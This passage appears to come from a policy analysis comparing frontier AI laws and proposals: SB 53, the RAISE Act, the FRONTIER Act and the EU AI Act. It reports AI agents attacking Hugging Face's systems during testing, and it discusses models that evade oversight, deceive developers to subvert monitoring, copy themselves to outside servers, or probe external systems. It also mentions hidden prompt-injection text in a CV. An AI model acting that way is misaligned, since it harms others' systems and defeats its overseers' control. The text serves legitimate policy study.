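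| Power to stop a release | Yes, with several options for limiting it | None |
| State laws | Federal law replaces them only if it is at least as strong as the framework, and only on the specific functions it covers | Federal law replaces those on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive framework is in place |

The two differ most in the power to stop a release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that borrows OpenAI's title, Khan (2026) objects that the deadline rule would make the evaluation weakest when CAISI was busiest. Publishing a warning does not prevent the release. Khan suggests a time-limited extension in place of automatic permission. She also questions the need for a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers and the government could examine them itself.

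OpenAI withholds a veto because, it argues, a strong system needs several sources of expertise and no single gatekeeper. It also wants to protect the practice of releasing models in stages and learning from each one. Khan accepts that keeping out a government censor is a legitimate aim. Learning from use is sensible for a model that merely gives bad advice, but it is a poor policy for one that might help someone start a pandemic, which is the kind of danger the blueprint is meant to address.

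OpenAI asked for more regulation after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had asked California to add rules to SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. On 9 September, Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" that would cover a few well-resourced laboratories and exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the call to incidents in which AI models had reached external systems during testing.

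The September post fills one gap in the blueprint. In June OpenAI proposed that companies report serious incidents involving deployed models, but that rule would have missed an attack during an internal test. Lehane would also require companies to give an organisation prompt written notice if a model, during development or evaluation, breaks into its protected systems and materially accesses, alters or destroys them. He also wants governments to agree on when AI development should slow or stop. However, he still refers Congress to the June blueprint and doesn't propose a power to block a release, so it is unclear who would stop a company that ignored the agreed limit.

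### Companies writing their own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic would both have to obey the rules they propose. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* describes OpenAI's list as requirements for itself and its competitors, and Anthropic's proposal includes penalties that rise with global revenue. When a company asks for costly duties on itself, that is some evidence that it takes the danger seriously.

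But such rules may also burden rivals more than Anthropic and OpenAI, which already publish safety frameworks and test reports. Khan compares the audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches as it enters the frontier. The burden depends on how large a company is when the rules begin to apply. If compliance cost 10 million dollars a year, a company that had just reached Anthropic's revenue threshold would pay 2% of its AI revenue, which is unlikely to keep anyone out of the market. OpenAI's blueprint gives no threshold, so nobody can do the same calculation for it.

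Khan also finds OpenAI's narrow definition of safety defensible and convenient. It covers the worst outcomes but leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses. These concerns prompt most AI regulation, and rules on them would impose continuing costs on a company selling AI products. This is a fair reason to distrust the companies if they claim that the law need only cover the risks on their list. Anthropic, however, says states should remain free to legislate on matters such as child safety and consumer protection.

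### Three conditions for a technology-specific rule

Wang and colleagues generally prefer rules on uses. They accept rules about a system's technical properties only when rules that ignore the technology are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. They give nuclear safety as a precedent, because a meltdown is too severe and irreversible for the law to wait until one happens.

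Biological misuse is certainly severe enough, but it is less clear that ordinary rules are impractical. Wang and colleagues describe the steps from a malicious idea to a pathogen's genome, then to a live organism, and finally to growing, testing and releasing it. The later steps require materials, equipment and skill. Governments can screen orders for DNA, license researchers and secure laboratories, and those controls work whether a plotter used a library or a chatbot. They would stop working if AI found a way to make a weapon from ordinary materials that nobody screens.

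Imposing duties on a model's developer is therefore easiest to justify when the model gives substantially more help than existing sources, and tests for dangerous capabilities should measure that difference. How much a safeguard hinders legitimate research depends on its design. A model that refuses every question about viruses also refuses vaccine researchers, while giving vetted laboratories fuller access hinders them much less. If the model does provide that much more help and vetted laboratories get fuller access, there is a good case for adding testing and restricted access to DNA screening, though replacing screening with them would be hard to justify.

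Loss of control most easily meets the test's requirement that rules on conduct be impractical, because there may be no human act to forbid. The danger also plainly comes from the technology. Plausibility is harder to establish, since Wang and colleagues ask for evidence and catastrophic losses of control have no historical record. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that agents can exceed their authority and damage someone else's systems, but it does not show how often such behaviour would lead to a catastrophe.

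The benefits of a rule on loss of control are also uncertain. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure either loss of control or recursive self-improvement, so a company could run every required test and learn little. Until better tests exist, requiring companies to monitor their systems and report incidents makes more sense than requiring an automatic halt triggered by a test score. Monitoring and reporting would also produce some of the missing evidence.

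### What a duty has to achieve to pay for itself

The condition about benefits and harms invites a calculation. The figures here are invented. Suppose that a safety duty costs each of 6 frontier developers 10 million dollars a year, or 60 million in total. An alternative duty costs each of 20,000 businesses that deploy AI only 50,000 dollars a year, but the total is 1 billion. Both are meant to prevent the same disaster, which would do 1 billion dollars of harm. A duty pays for itself if:

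*reduction in yearly probability × size of the harm ≥ yearly cost*

To break even, the duty on developers has to reduce the yearly probability of the disaster by 60 million ÷ 1 billion, or 6 percentage points, for example from 10% to 4%. The duty on deployers has to reduce it by 100 percentage points, so it would break even only if the disaster were certain every year without the duty and impossible with it. Each developer pays 200 times as much as each deployer, but the total bill for developers is about one-seventeenth of the total for deployers.

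This looks like a decisive win for frontier targeting, but it depends on the size of the disaster:

| Size of the harm | Reduction needed from the duty on 6 developers | Reduction needed from the duty on 20,000 deployers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion dollars | 6 percentage points | 100 percentage points |
| 10 billion dollars | 0.6 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| 100 billion dollars | 0.06 percentage points | 1 percentage point |

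If the disaster would cost 100 billion dollars, even the duty on deployers might be worth its cost. If it would cost 1 billion dollars and its yearly probability is only 2%, neither duty would be worth its cost, because breaking even would require cutting that probability by at least 6 percentage points. Wang and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to give catastrophic harms a precise probability, so a legislator cannot tell which case is real. Experience would not settle the question either, because a reduction of 0.06 percentage points prevents about one disaster every 1,700 years, which is too rare for a regulator to observe.

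Whatever the probability of a catastrophe, the broad duty on deployers has to prevent about 17 times as much expected harm as the narrow duty on developers to justify its cost. Someone who knows what the duties cost and thinks developers control most of the danger can therefore prefer the narrow duty to the broad one without estimating that probability. Showing that the narrow duty is better than no duty still requires some estimate of it.

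The calculation also includes only harm from catastrophes. If the duty on deployers prevented $60,000 a year in harm from fraud, discrimination and ordinary mistakes at each business, it would pay for itself even if it prevented no catastrophes.

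## How frontier AI laws set their scope, duties and enforcement

People who agree that frontier developers should have duties still have to decide which companies to cover, what those companies must do, and what happens if they refuse. Four American texts specify all three in detail.

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from the AI law archive AGORA, reproduces the full text. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. She had complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Amendments in March 2026 brought the act close to California's law, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has approved a similar measure, SB 315, which the think tank CSIS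 compares with the other two laws in *Toward a Federal Framework*.

The fourth text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, is still a bill. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) and the sponsors' announcement date its introduction to 23 July 2026, although the text carries a drafting stamp of 22 July.

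To see how the rules work, imagine a company called Larkspur that builds general-purpose models and sells them across the United States.

### Scope: does the law cover Larkspur?

In California, New York and the federal bill, the answer depends first on computing power. A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Larkspur can estimate its own figure with a common rule of thumb:

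*training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Working out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction takes about 4 more.

Larkspur's current model has 200 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens:

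*6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP*

That is less than a fifth of the American threshold, so Larkspur has no duties under these laws, although the model exceeds the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would take an estimated 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds. If Larkspur starts training a model with 1.2 trillion parameters on the same text, the estimate is 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Larkspur becomes a frontier developer as soon as training begins.

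The formula covers only the main training run, but SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A company that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations in the main run would exceed the threshold if it used another 3 × 10²⁵ in this later training.

Most of the duties also depend on the company's size. California reserves them for "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York now uses the same figure, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The federal bill has three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the ones below it:

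| Tier in the FRONTIER Act | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model above 10²⁶ operations | Public reports on new models, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration, summaries of risks from internal use |
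| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, defends the spending test as a way to spare start-ups. The test also covers some companies that California's does not. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors and spent $3 billion on AI, but has earned only $60 million, would count as large under the federal bill but not in California. Conversely, only California would count as large a software company that earns $600 million a year and has trained one frontier model, but has spent just $700 million on AI in three years.

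Few companies meet any of these tests. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10²⁶ operations, from xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Those counts are outside estimates, and developers often keep the real figures secret, so three is probably too low. The LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* puts roughly five companies in the top federal tier.

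Suppose Larkspur had $600 million in revenue last year and has spent $3 billion on AI over three years. It would then be a large frontier developer under California's law, New York's law and the federal bill.

### Which catastrophes count

The duties concern catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines in two parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

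- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois use the same level of harm, according to CSIS, and so does the federal bill.

This definition leaves out many kinds of harm. If fraudsters used Larkspur's model to steal $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, the victims would lose $2 billion, but a court would probably treat the thefts as 200,000 separate incidents. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage, however large. The definition also excludes harm from information that anyone could have found elsewhere in much the same form.

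California's list also has a gap on misuse. It leaves out a cyberattack by a hacker who uses Larkspur's model as an assistant and directs every step, because a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The FRONTIER Act would close this gap by adding help with a "cyber weapon". It would also replace "expert-level" help with help that "is not publicly available", which comes closer to measuring how much the model adds to existing sources.

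### Why a fixed threshold misses capable models over time

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose the ability to break into a power grid's control system first appears in models that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that better methods halve this number every year (an invented rate). A year later, a developer needs 10²⁶ operations, which is at the threshold but not above it. After three years, it needs 2.5 × 10²⁵. A company could then build a model as dangerous as the original without having any duties under these laws.

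The number of models above the threshold is likely to keep growing. If the threshold stays unchanged, it can cover more models whose abilities have become ordinary and still miss small models with dangerous abilities.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model with a purported cost of only $6 million. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, if their computing cost was at least $5 million. CSIS thinks R1 probably prompted this provision. Legislators later removed it, and the final law has nothing in its place. CSIS sees a good reason for the removal, since a rule specific to distillation would miss small, powerful models that developers make in other ways. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would instead cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer had spent over $100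 million on models in the previous year.

The obvious remedy is to update the threshold. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, though only the Legislature can change them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them, but not lower them. This restriction is odd because the bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider efficiency gains, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. California's legislators acknowledged the problem in SB 53, which includes a finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

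### Duties: what Larkspur must do

Larkspur has to publish a safety framework under all four texts. They differ more on who checks it, how quickly the company must report trouble, and whether its employees can safely speak up:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Federal FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
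| Report if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit or evaluation | Optional, but the company must disclose its use | Optional, but the company must disclose its use | Required | Required for large developers, with a further assessment for very large ones |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | No |

In its safety framework, Larkspur explains how it will find and manage catastrophic risks. SB 53 lists the topics the framework must cover, including the test results that would indicate danger, the safeguards those results would trigger, and how the company decides whether to release a model. Larkspur chooses what to write under each topic, but the law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If Larkspur promises not to release any model that can guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus until the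 model's safeguards withstand expert attack, releasing one earlier would be illegal.

This rewards vague commitments, because the attorney general would have little to enforce if Larkspur had promised only to "take appropriate steps". The FRONTIER Act would reduce the problem by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. Under either text, Larkspur can weaken its framework as long as it publishes its reasons for a material change within 30 days.

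The two main dangers, misuse and loss of control, call for different capability tests and safeguards. For misuse, testers measure how much a model helps someone with a harmful task, and the company can respond by training it to refuse, watching for suspicious accounts or limiting access to vetted customers. For loss of control, testers also need to know what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for anything harmful, such as whether it hides its actions or works around restrictions. Training it to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent such behavior, so the company has to limit what the model can reach, monitor it and be able to shut it off.

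A developer can lose control of a model before releasing it, so rules on internal use matter. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. New York also requires quarterly summaries, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule.

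Larkspur must also explain how it protects its model weights, the parameters that make up the finished model. Securing the weights is mainly a defence against misuse, because a thief who has them can run the model privately, train away its refusals and avoid every limit on customer access. It also helps prevent loss of control by making it harder for a model to copy itself to an outside server.

Before or when it releases a new frontier model, Larkspur must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, along with a summary of its risk assessments. The report helps customers compare developers. It does less to address loss of control, because Larkspur doesn't have to publish anything while it is still testing the model or using it internally. Larkspur can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and why.

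### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Suppose thieves copy the weights of Larkspur's new model, and the company finds out the same day. The FRONTIER Act would require Larkspur to tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours. California counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury", so Larkspur would not have to tell the state until someone was hurt. The thieves might have sold copies by then.

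In California, Larkspur would have to report a loss of control only if it caused death or bodily injury, or amounted to a catastrophe. The federal bill requires a report of any loss of control but doesn't define the term, so a cautious company might report every misbehaving agent and a bolder one might report nothing.

California requires developers to report one warning sign even if no one has been injured, which is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is probably the most useful part of the definition for loss of control, although the developer has to notice the deception.

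A quick report gives the authorities a chance to limit the damage, for example by warning DNA suppliers that a model without safeguards is circulating or by telling other AI laboratories to check their own systems for the same fault. The public would learn much less, because the reports are confidential and California will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

A company may also decide that an incident doesn't qualify, and then only an employee can reveal it. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. If a dismissed employee shows that speaking up contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear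 and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

These special protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who learn of a danger have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. CSIS describes such protections as cheap and effective, and calls their removal from the RAISE Act a missed opportunity. Congress may miss the same opportunity. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act had a section against retaliation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but the bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced does not. The bill would let members of the public report incidents confidentially. An employee could also send a report this way, but the act would not protect them if the company found out.

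### Outside audits

Lawmakers have struggled to keep audit requirements in their bills. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's bill also began with an audit requirement but lost it after fierce opposition. But according to CSIS, the approved version of Illinois' SB 315 includes one.

The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside check. A large developer such as Larkspur would hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. A very large developer would also need a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough, since an auditor could correctly certify that a company had followed a bad framework. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* presents this verification as an advantage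 over technical standards written into law, because the verifiers can change their methods as models change.

The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would have another 7 days to give an opinion on whether the planned response is adequate. If new evidence undermined an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to report that within a week. The bill does not itself require the company to follow the recommendations, but the Under Secretary could require corrective action through regulations.

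The verifier applies a permissive standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a company expects a model to produce $20 billion in benefits, and the model has a 5% chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $200 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes, although few people would accept those odds for a nuclear power station. The test also doesn't account for how benefits and risks are distributed. Customers and shareholders may receive most of the benefits while people who never used the model bear the risk.

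Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomes the bill as a step towards a competitive market of verifiers. Competition might lower prices and improve methods, but developers could still choose a lenient verifier. The bill guards against this mainly through licensing. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had assessed failed to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the company ignored. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, perhaps including trivial ones. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill shields licensed verifiers from claims over catastrophes except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

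California legislators have proposed other arrangements. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as he introduced it in 2025, would have let the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have used a certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Certification was voluntary, so a careless developer could have skipped it, and the defence might have left victims of a wrongly certified model with no compensation. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, from the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct to it. This would help expose bad auditors, but the bill would not require developers to hire a good one.

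Audits for misuse and loss of control are limited by the quality of the tests they rely on. They are better suited to misuse, because an auditor can check that the model's refusals work and that the company vets its customers. For loss of control, an auditor can at least confirm that monitoring exists and that someone reads the alerts.

### Enforcement: what happens if Larkspur doesn't comply

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring the case. A $1 million fine would be about 0.17% of Larkspur's $600 million annual revenue. The law's section on fines applies only to large developers, even though smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic information about their models.

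New York's fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster notes that the maximums were $10 million and $30 million before the amendments. People harmed by a violation cannot sue under the act, according to *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, an article from the insurance publisher IRMI. Unlike California, New York gives a regulator, the state's Department of Financial Services, the power to write further rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that large developers must file disclosure statements every two years and pay fees.

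The federal fine would also be up to $1 million, but it would apply to each day that a violation continues. If Larkspur published its framework 90 days late, it would owe California at most $1 million if a court treated the delay as one violation, but it could owe the federal government up to $90 million. The US attorney general, or any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports, could also ask a court to order compliance.

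A court order of that kind would make Larkspur publish the framework or hire the auditor, but it would not stop Larkspur from releasing a dangerous model if the paperwork was complete. Registration would not stop the release either. A large developer would need a current disclosure statement and a paid fee to develop or operate a frontier model, but this is weaker than a licence because the bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds for refusing a company that files and pays.

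### The emergency order

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A verifier that found such a risk at a very large developer would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

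Suppose the Secretary learns that Larkspur's new model has been probing systems outside the company. The procedure would run as follows:

1. The Secretary serves a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. Larkspur normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
2. Larkspur has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
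3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue it, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but needs a new finding each time.

If Larkspur waited until day 10 to request the hearing and the Secretary took the full 30 days, only 5 days would remain to issue the final order. Larkspur could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the court could set it aside only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Before the final order, a court could suspend a provisional order only on a claim that the law was unconstitutional. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

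This is the strongest tool in any of the four texts against loss of control, because it covers a model that exists only inside the company. Its value against misuse depends on how Larkspur distributed the model. If customers use it through Larkspur's servers, an order can cut them off within hours. If Larkspur published the weights, the order would bind the company, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded a copy.

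The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models that learned substantially from its outputs. This partly makes up for the limits of the compute threshold, because the order could cover a small copy that would never have counted as a frontier model.

The trigger is less strict than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which requires only the risk, not the catastrophe, to be present or impending. A Secretary could argue that any model with dangerous abilities poses a present risk, even if no disaster is close. A more cautious Secretary might read the same words narrowly and never act. The Secretary, a political appointee, must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but would make the final decision.

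In return, developers would get some protection, because no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. The government has already restricted access to models in a less orderly way. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable.

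It is less clear that the government could use the power well. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* is the title of a LessWrong post, and the bill's text supports that criticism. The Under Secretary's position appears in the definitions, with a line about who appoints the holder. The bill sets no budget or staff for work that includes writing three sets of regulations in 180 days, and the only fees it creates are for registration.

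### Whether federal law should replace state law

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. Because the ban covers enforcement, it would apply to existing state laws despite the word "new". States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and apply general laws such as those on fraud. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

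Its sponsors argue that developers need one clear national standard. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters warned against a "fifty-state patchwork". A single standard would be simpler for Larkspur, but it would also be stricter than California's in several ways, with faster incident reports, a compulsory audit and daily fines. The burden of differing state laws is easy to exaggerate, because they already have much in common and SB 53 lets California accept a federal incident report instead of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict.

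Other companies would escape duties they have now. For example, the software company that earns $600 million but has spent only $700 million on AI would no longer need a safety framework. The bill also gives developers a year to publish their frameworks, but has no matching delay for the clause that displaces state law. As the July text stands, California could lose the power to enforce its framework rules up to a year before the federal ones applied.

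Opposition to preemption crosses party lines. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called it a "non-starter" when the earlier draft appeared in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. CSIS would rather treat the states as test beds for a federal law. Its comparison supports this to some extent, since the states have taken different approaches to audits and whistleblowers, and Congress could learn which ones work. But the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect and SB 53 is barely a year old, so Congress has few results to learn from.

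In November 2026 Trahan began to rework the bill. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would widen incident reporting, add disclosure and audit duties on recursive self-improvement, and displace only state laws less stringent than the federal one. The federal law would then set a minimum that states could exceed.

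That would remove state regulators' main objection, but developers would not get the single standard they were promised. It could also be hard to apply, because SB 53 is weaker than the July bill on deadlines but stronger on whistleblowers. A court would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one duty at a time.

Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. That will be easier once Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Any bill that Congress has not passed by then lapses, so she would have to introduce the new version as a new bill.

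## The European Union's tiers of risk, and the objection from rights

The American frontier laws place duties on a few large developers and ignore a small firm that sells software for sorting job applications. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers both, which makes it the broadest of the risk-based AI laws. Nobody has to calculate the risk of each product, because legislators made the estimate in advance by sorting uses into levels:

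| Level | Example | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Software that infers employees' emotions from their faces | Nobody may sell or use it, apart from stated exceptions |
| High-risk systems | Software that scores job applicants | Testing, documentation, human oversight and other duties |
| Transparency duties | A customer-service chatbot | People must know that they are dealing with AI |
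| Everything else | A spam filter | Almost nothing, beyond helping staff to understand AI |

The levels can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants would be high-risk and would also have to identify itself as AI.

Within each level the rules are close to blanket rules. Software that helps a bakery choose one assistant has to meet the same requirements as software that sorts 50,000 applications for a multinational, although the bakery's software has a far smaller expected harm. Applying the same requirements is cheaper than assessing every customer separately, but it makes the boundaries between levels very important.

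### A CV-screening tool, step by step

Suppose a Danish company sells a program called Siftwell, which has learned from past hiring decisions to read CVs and give each applicant a score from 0 to 100. Employers interview the 20 people with the highest scores. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the current rules for classifying it:

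1. **Is it an AI system?** Yes, because it infers from its input how to produce a prediction or recommendation.
2. **Is it a prohibited practice?** No. But if Siftwell also analysed video interviews and claimed to detect nervousness in applicants' faces, that feature would probably fall under the ban on inferring emotions at work.
3. **Is it part of a regulated product?** Article 6(1) covers AI in products such as lifts and medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. Siftwell isn't one of these.
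4. **Is its purpose on the list in Annex III?** Yes. Point 4(a) covers recruitment, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates, so Siftwell is high-risk unless an exemption applies.
5. **Does Article 6(3) exempt it?** No, because it profiles people.

The exemption is for systems that have a listed purpose but pose no significant risk of harm. To qualify, a system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or only prepare for an assessment. A program that put every CV into the same layout would probably qualify. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Under EU data protection law, profiling includes automatically using personal data to predict how well someone will perform at work.

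A hiring tool may be high-risk if it materially influences decisions, even when a manager makes the final decision (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). This comes from draft guidelines that the European Commission put out for consultation until 23 July 2026 (*Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*). In one of the Commission's examples, a system that recommends candidates to employers and vacancies to jobseekers cannot use the exemption, because its recommendations directly affect who gets referred. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, so a company cannot also use it to avoid having its system classified as high-risk.

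Each company classifies its own product. If it claims the exemption, it must document its reasons and register the product in an EU database before selling it, and a national authority can request the documentation. A company that judges its own product too leniently may therefore avoid the rules until an authority reviews its assessment.

Siftwell's maker would have these main duties:

| Duty | What it means for Siftwell |
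|---|---|
| Risk management | Find out how the scores could harm applicants, reduce those risks and keep the analysis up to date |
| Data governance | Check whether the past hiring decisions it learned from favoured one sex or ethnic group |
| Documentation and logs | Describe how the system works and record its operation, so that an inspector can trace a problem |
| Information for employers | Explain how accurate the scores are and when they become unreliable |
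| Human oversight | Make sure a recruiter can interpret a score and override it |
| Accuracy and security | Test performance and resist tricks, such as hidden text in a CV telling the system to give full marks |

The maker then checks its own compliance and signs a declaration. Recital 43 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act this year, indicates that among the uses in Annex III only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. The employer must follow the instructions, appoint a competent person to oversee the system, keep the logs and tell applicants that it is using the system. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain Siftwell's role in the decision.

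### Why general-purpose models did not fit

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 sorted systems into risk levels by their intended purpose, which the provider specifies. That works for Siftwell, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, so its risk level would change with each product built on it.

If Siftwell's maker had built it on a larger company's language model, the maker would be responsible for bias in training data it had never seen, and it might be unable to correct that bias. A list of uses would also not cover a model's ability to help someone make a virus, since no company would give that as the intended purpose.

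By November 2023 negotiators were discussing stricter duties for more powerful models, which Germany, France and Italy then opposed. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the reversal to pressure from the countries' own AI companies and warned that it could jeopardise the entire Act. In a joint paper quoted by TechInformed, the three governments argued that "the AI Act regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". They wanted developers to publish model cards, which are standard descriptions of a model, under compulsory codes of conduct. According to Euractiv (2023), there would have been no sanctions at first.

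This was again the argument for regulating uses, and it has the same difficulty when nobody can find the misuser. It would also have left companies like Siftwell's maker responsible for defects that only their suppliers could fix. The governments' objection to "un-tested norms" was stronger. Few people in 2023 had tested models for dangerous abilities, so a detailed test written into the statute could easily have been the wrong one.

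Negotiators reached a compromise that December. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, must also test those models, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

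The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so Larkspur's existing model would be in this tier, though Larkspur could try to persuade the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also add a smaller model with comparable abilities or reach, and can change the threshold without waiting for a new law. These powers deal with the main weakness of a fixed threshold better than California's law does, provided the Commission has enough expert staff to notice which small models are dangerous.

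### The Code of Practice

The three governments' preferred instrument survived in a different form, as the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It explains how providers can meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must still meet those duties and show in some other way that it complies.

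The Code's safety chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory with a model in the upper tier must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
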